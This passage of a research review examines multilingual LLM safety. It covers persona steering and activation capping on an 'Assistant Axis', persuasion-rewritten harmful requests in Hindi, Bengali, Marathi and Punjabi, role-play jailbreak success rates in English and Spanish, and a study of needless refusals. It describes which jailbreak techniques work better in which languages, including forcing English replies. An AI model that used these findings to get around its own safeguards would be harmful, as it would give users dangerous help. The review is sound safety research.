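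Steering isn't a reliable stand-in for a persona prompt either. In Li and colleagues' English experiment, Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers 3.8% of the time when a prompt described a highly conscientious and agreeable persona, and 81.8% of the time when the researchers steered it toward the same traits. A steering result can show that an axis affects safety, but not how safely the model will behave when a user asks it to play a character.

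The English threshold for a safeguard called activation capping also doesn't transfer to other languages. Capping sets a minimum position on the Assistant Axis and raises the model's state to that minimum whenever it falls below. With a threshold chosen from English activations, the default state stays unchanged in English but falls below the minimum in all 30 other languages. A developer who used that threshold would alter ordinary answers in every language except English, most of all in the languages with the least web text. Yoo and colleagues didn't test whether this makes the answers safer or just worse.

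### The Chinese exception

The Chinese axis has a similarity of only 0.621 to the English axis, the lowest of any high-resource language. It is also the longest of all 31, so Qwen's default state in Chinese is unusually far from its role-play states. Chinese was the only language in the test where the role-play instruction produced no clearly harmful help.

Alibaba, a Chinese company, probably gave Qwen more safety and conduct training in Chinese than the language's share of Common Crawl suggests. Yoo and colleagues propose that following rules is a larger part of the model's assistant character in Chinese. This fits the words most associated with the Chinese axis, which include "adherence" at the assistant end. This is the best hint in the study that safety training in a language protects against role-play in that language. But the evidence comes from one language in one model, and Alibaba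 hasn't published how much training data it used in each language.

The translations are a weakness throughout. GPT-5.6 Sol translated the roles and questions, and no human checked its work. A clumsy Swahili description of a role could by itself make the model play that role less often and move the Swahili axis away from the English one. Ivanova's experiment on refusal directions has a similar problem, because the checks of its Tajik and Bashkir translations relied on knowledge of related languages.

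### Persuasion in Indian languages

A request can also be persuasive without assigning a character. In *IndicSafeEval*, Mondal, Mamta and colleagues (2026) rewrote 300 harmful questions with six persuasion techniques and translated them from English into Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi. They gave the prompts to five open models with 4 to 24 billion parameters, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the answers. Human annotators judged a sample and found slightly fewer harmful answers than Gemini did (67% against 73%).

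Harmful answers were most common in Hindi, at 72.3%. English, Marathi and Bengali were all close to 66%, and Punjabi was lowest at 58.6%. If weaker safety training explained the order, English should have had the lowest rate.

Mondal and colleagues argue that models give more harmful answers in languages they write well. Much of the evidence comes from Llama-3-Nanda-10B, a model trained mainly on Hindi and English. It gave harmful answers to 68% of the Hindi requests but only 26% of the Bengali and 23% of the Punjabi ones. Across the other models, the average rate of harmful answers is highest in Bengali (76%), followed by Hindi and Marathi (both about 74%) and Punjabi (67%).

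But fluency doesn't fully explain Nanda's results. The judge recorded explicit refusals for 60% of the Bengali requests and 55% of the Punjabi ones, compared with 15% in Hindi. A model whose only problem was bad Punjabi would produce confused answers more often than refusals. Training on Hindi instructions may have made Nanda more likely to comply in Hindi, or the judge may have counted it as a refusal when Nanda said it couldn't answer.

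In a further test, the team kept the Punjabi requests about illegal activity but added an instruction to reply in English. The share of harmful answers rose from 68.9% to 82.2%, or from 124 to 148 of 180 if the test used all 30 questions in all six versions. The requests were otherwise the same, so part of the apparent safety in Punjabi came from the language of the answer. Qwen3-8B's answers to identical requests were also less harmful in Punjabi than in Bengali or Hindi. But Gemini may judge English answers more accurately than Punjabi ones, which would also make the Punjabi answers look safer.

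These rates show how often persuasion succeeds, but most don't show how much harm it adds. To measure the added harm, Mondal and colleagues compared persuasive and plain versions of the requests in three models. Across the four Indian languages, persuasion raised the rate of harmful answers by 39 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, 32 for Gemma3-4B and 11 for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's rise was small because it already complied with many plain requests in those languages. Calculating the same difference in English would show whether persuasion does more damage in Punjabi or Hindi than in English.

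Which language gets more harmful answers also depends on the model. On requests about physical harm, GPT-4o mini gave harmful answers 52% of the time in Punjabi and 35% in Hindi, which fits the usual pattern of weaker safety in languages with less training text. Llama-3.3-70B showed the opposite, with 39% in Punjabi and 48% in Hindi.

In longer conversations, too, there doesn't seem to be a simple link between the amount of training text in a language and harmful assistance. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) tested AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, by pressuring them over several turns in seven languages. The agents didn't consistently give more harmful assistance in languages other than English. Urdu and Telugu, which had the least training text of the seven, were rarely among the two worst languages for the three models compared.

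### Role-play in English and Spanish

*Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) compared American English with Mexican Spanish. Red-teamers wrote 363 attacks in English, each in a text-only version and a version with an image, and native speakers translated them. Nine annotators in each language then rated four models' answers. An attack counted as successful if an annotator saw any harm in the answer.

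| Model | Successful attacks, English | Successful attacks, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.3% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Pixtral Large (Mistral) | 50.5% | 32.0% |
| Qwen Omni | 31.2% | 35.6% |

Role-play lost more of its effect in Spanish than any other verbal technique. In English, it had 3.2 times the odds of success of a baseline technique that pads the request with distractions. In Spanish it had 1.5 times the odds, so its advantage over the baseline halved. The paper gives an odds ratio of 0.45 for role-play's change in effectiveness from English to Spanish, but the detailed results suggest that this figure is an interaction that measures the change relative to the baseline, since 1.5 divided by 3.2 is about 0.45. Attacks also succeeded less often in Spanish overall (22.6% against 27.8%), so role-play probably became less effective in absolute terms as well.

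Ford and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which they say teaches models to recognise the rhetoric of English attacks. That would seem to predict the reverse, because a model that recognises an attack only in English should be easier to fool in Spanish. A simpler explanation is that people wrote the attacks to work in English and translation weakened them. The researchers object that harmful images became more effective in Spanish, which poor translation wouldn't explain. But image attacks overall also succeeded less often in Spanish (22%) than in English (27%), so the objection applies only to one type of image.

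Separate groups of annotators judged the two languages, and the Spanish group may have been more lenient. Leniency can't be the whole explanation, because the Spanish group rated Qwen Omni as more harmful in Spanish than the English group did in English. Spanish is a high-resource language, and its axis is the closest to the English one in Qwen3-32B. If role-play is less effective even in Spanish, an English attack can weaken in a language that is well covered, but we can't infer from this result what happens in Swahili.

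### Has anyone tested personas, thinking and language together?

None of these experiments varied persona, language and reasoning together. Deng and colleagues varied both the role-play instruction and the language, but used models that don't write a thinking trace. Li and colleagues gave personas to reasoning models without changing the language or switching thinking off. Yoo and colleagues used a model whose thinking can be switched on or off, but didn't compare the two settings. Touchent varied the language of the reasoning in the nuclear war game, but every model kept the same adviser role.

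The evidence on needless refusals also has a gap. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) examined how 15 personas affect refusals of harmless requests in 16 open models, and lists prompt language as a factor it did not test.

Experiments on Qwen3-32B could fill most of these gaps, because it can run with thinking on or off and researchers already have its Assistant Axis in 31 languages. The smallest complete design has eight conditions, which combine two languages (English and one other), a persona or none, and thinking on or off. The persona should be a plain character, without orders to ignore safety rules, written in the same language as the request. MultiJail alone would be too small to detect a subtle effect. With one answer to each of its 315 requests in each condition and unsafe response rates near 50%, the estimate of how much thinking changes the persona's effect on the language gap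 would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points.
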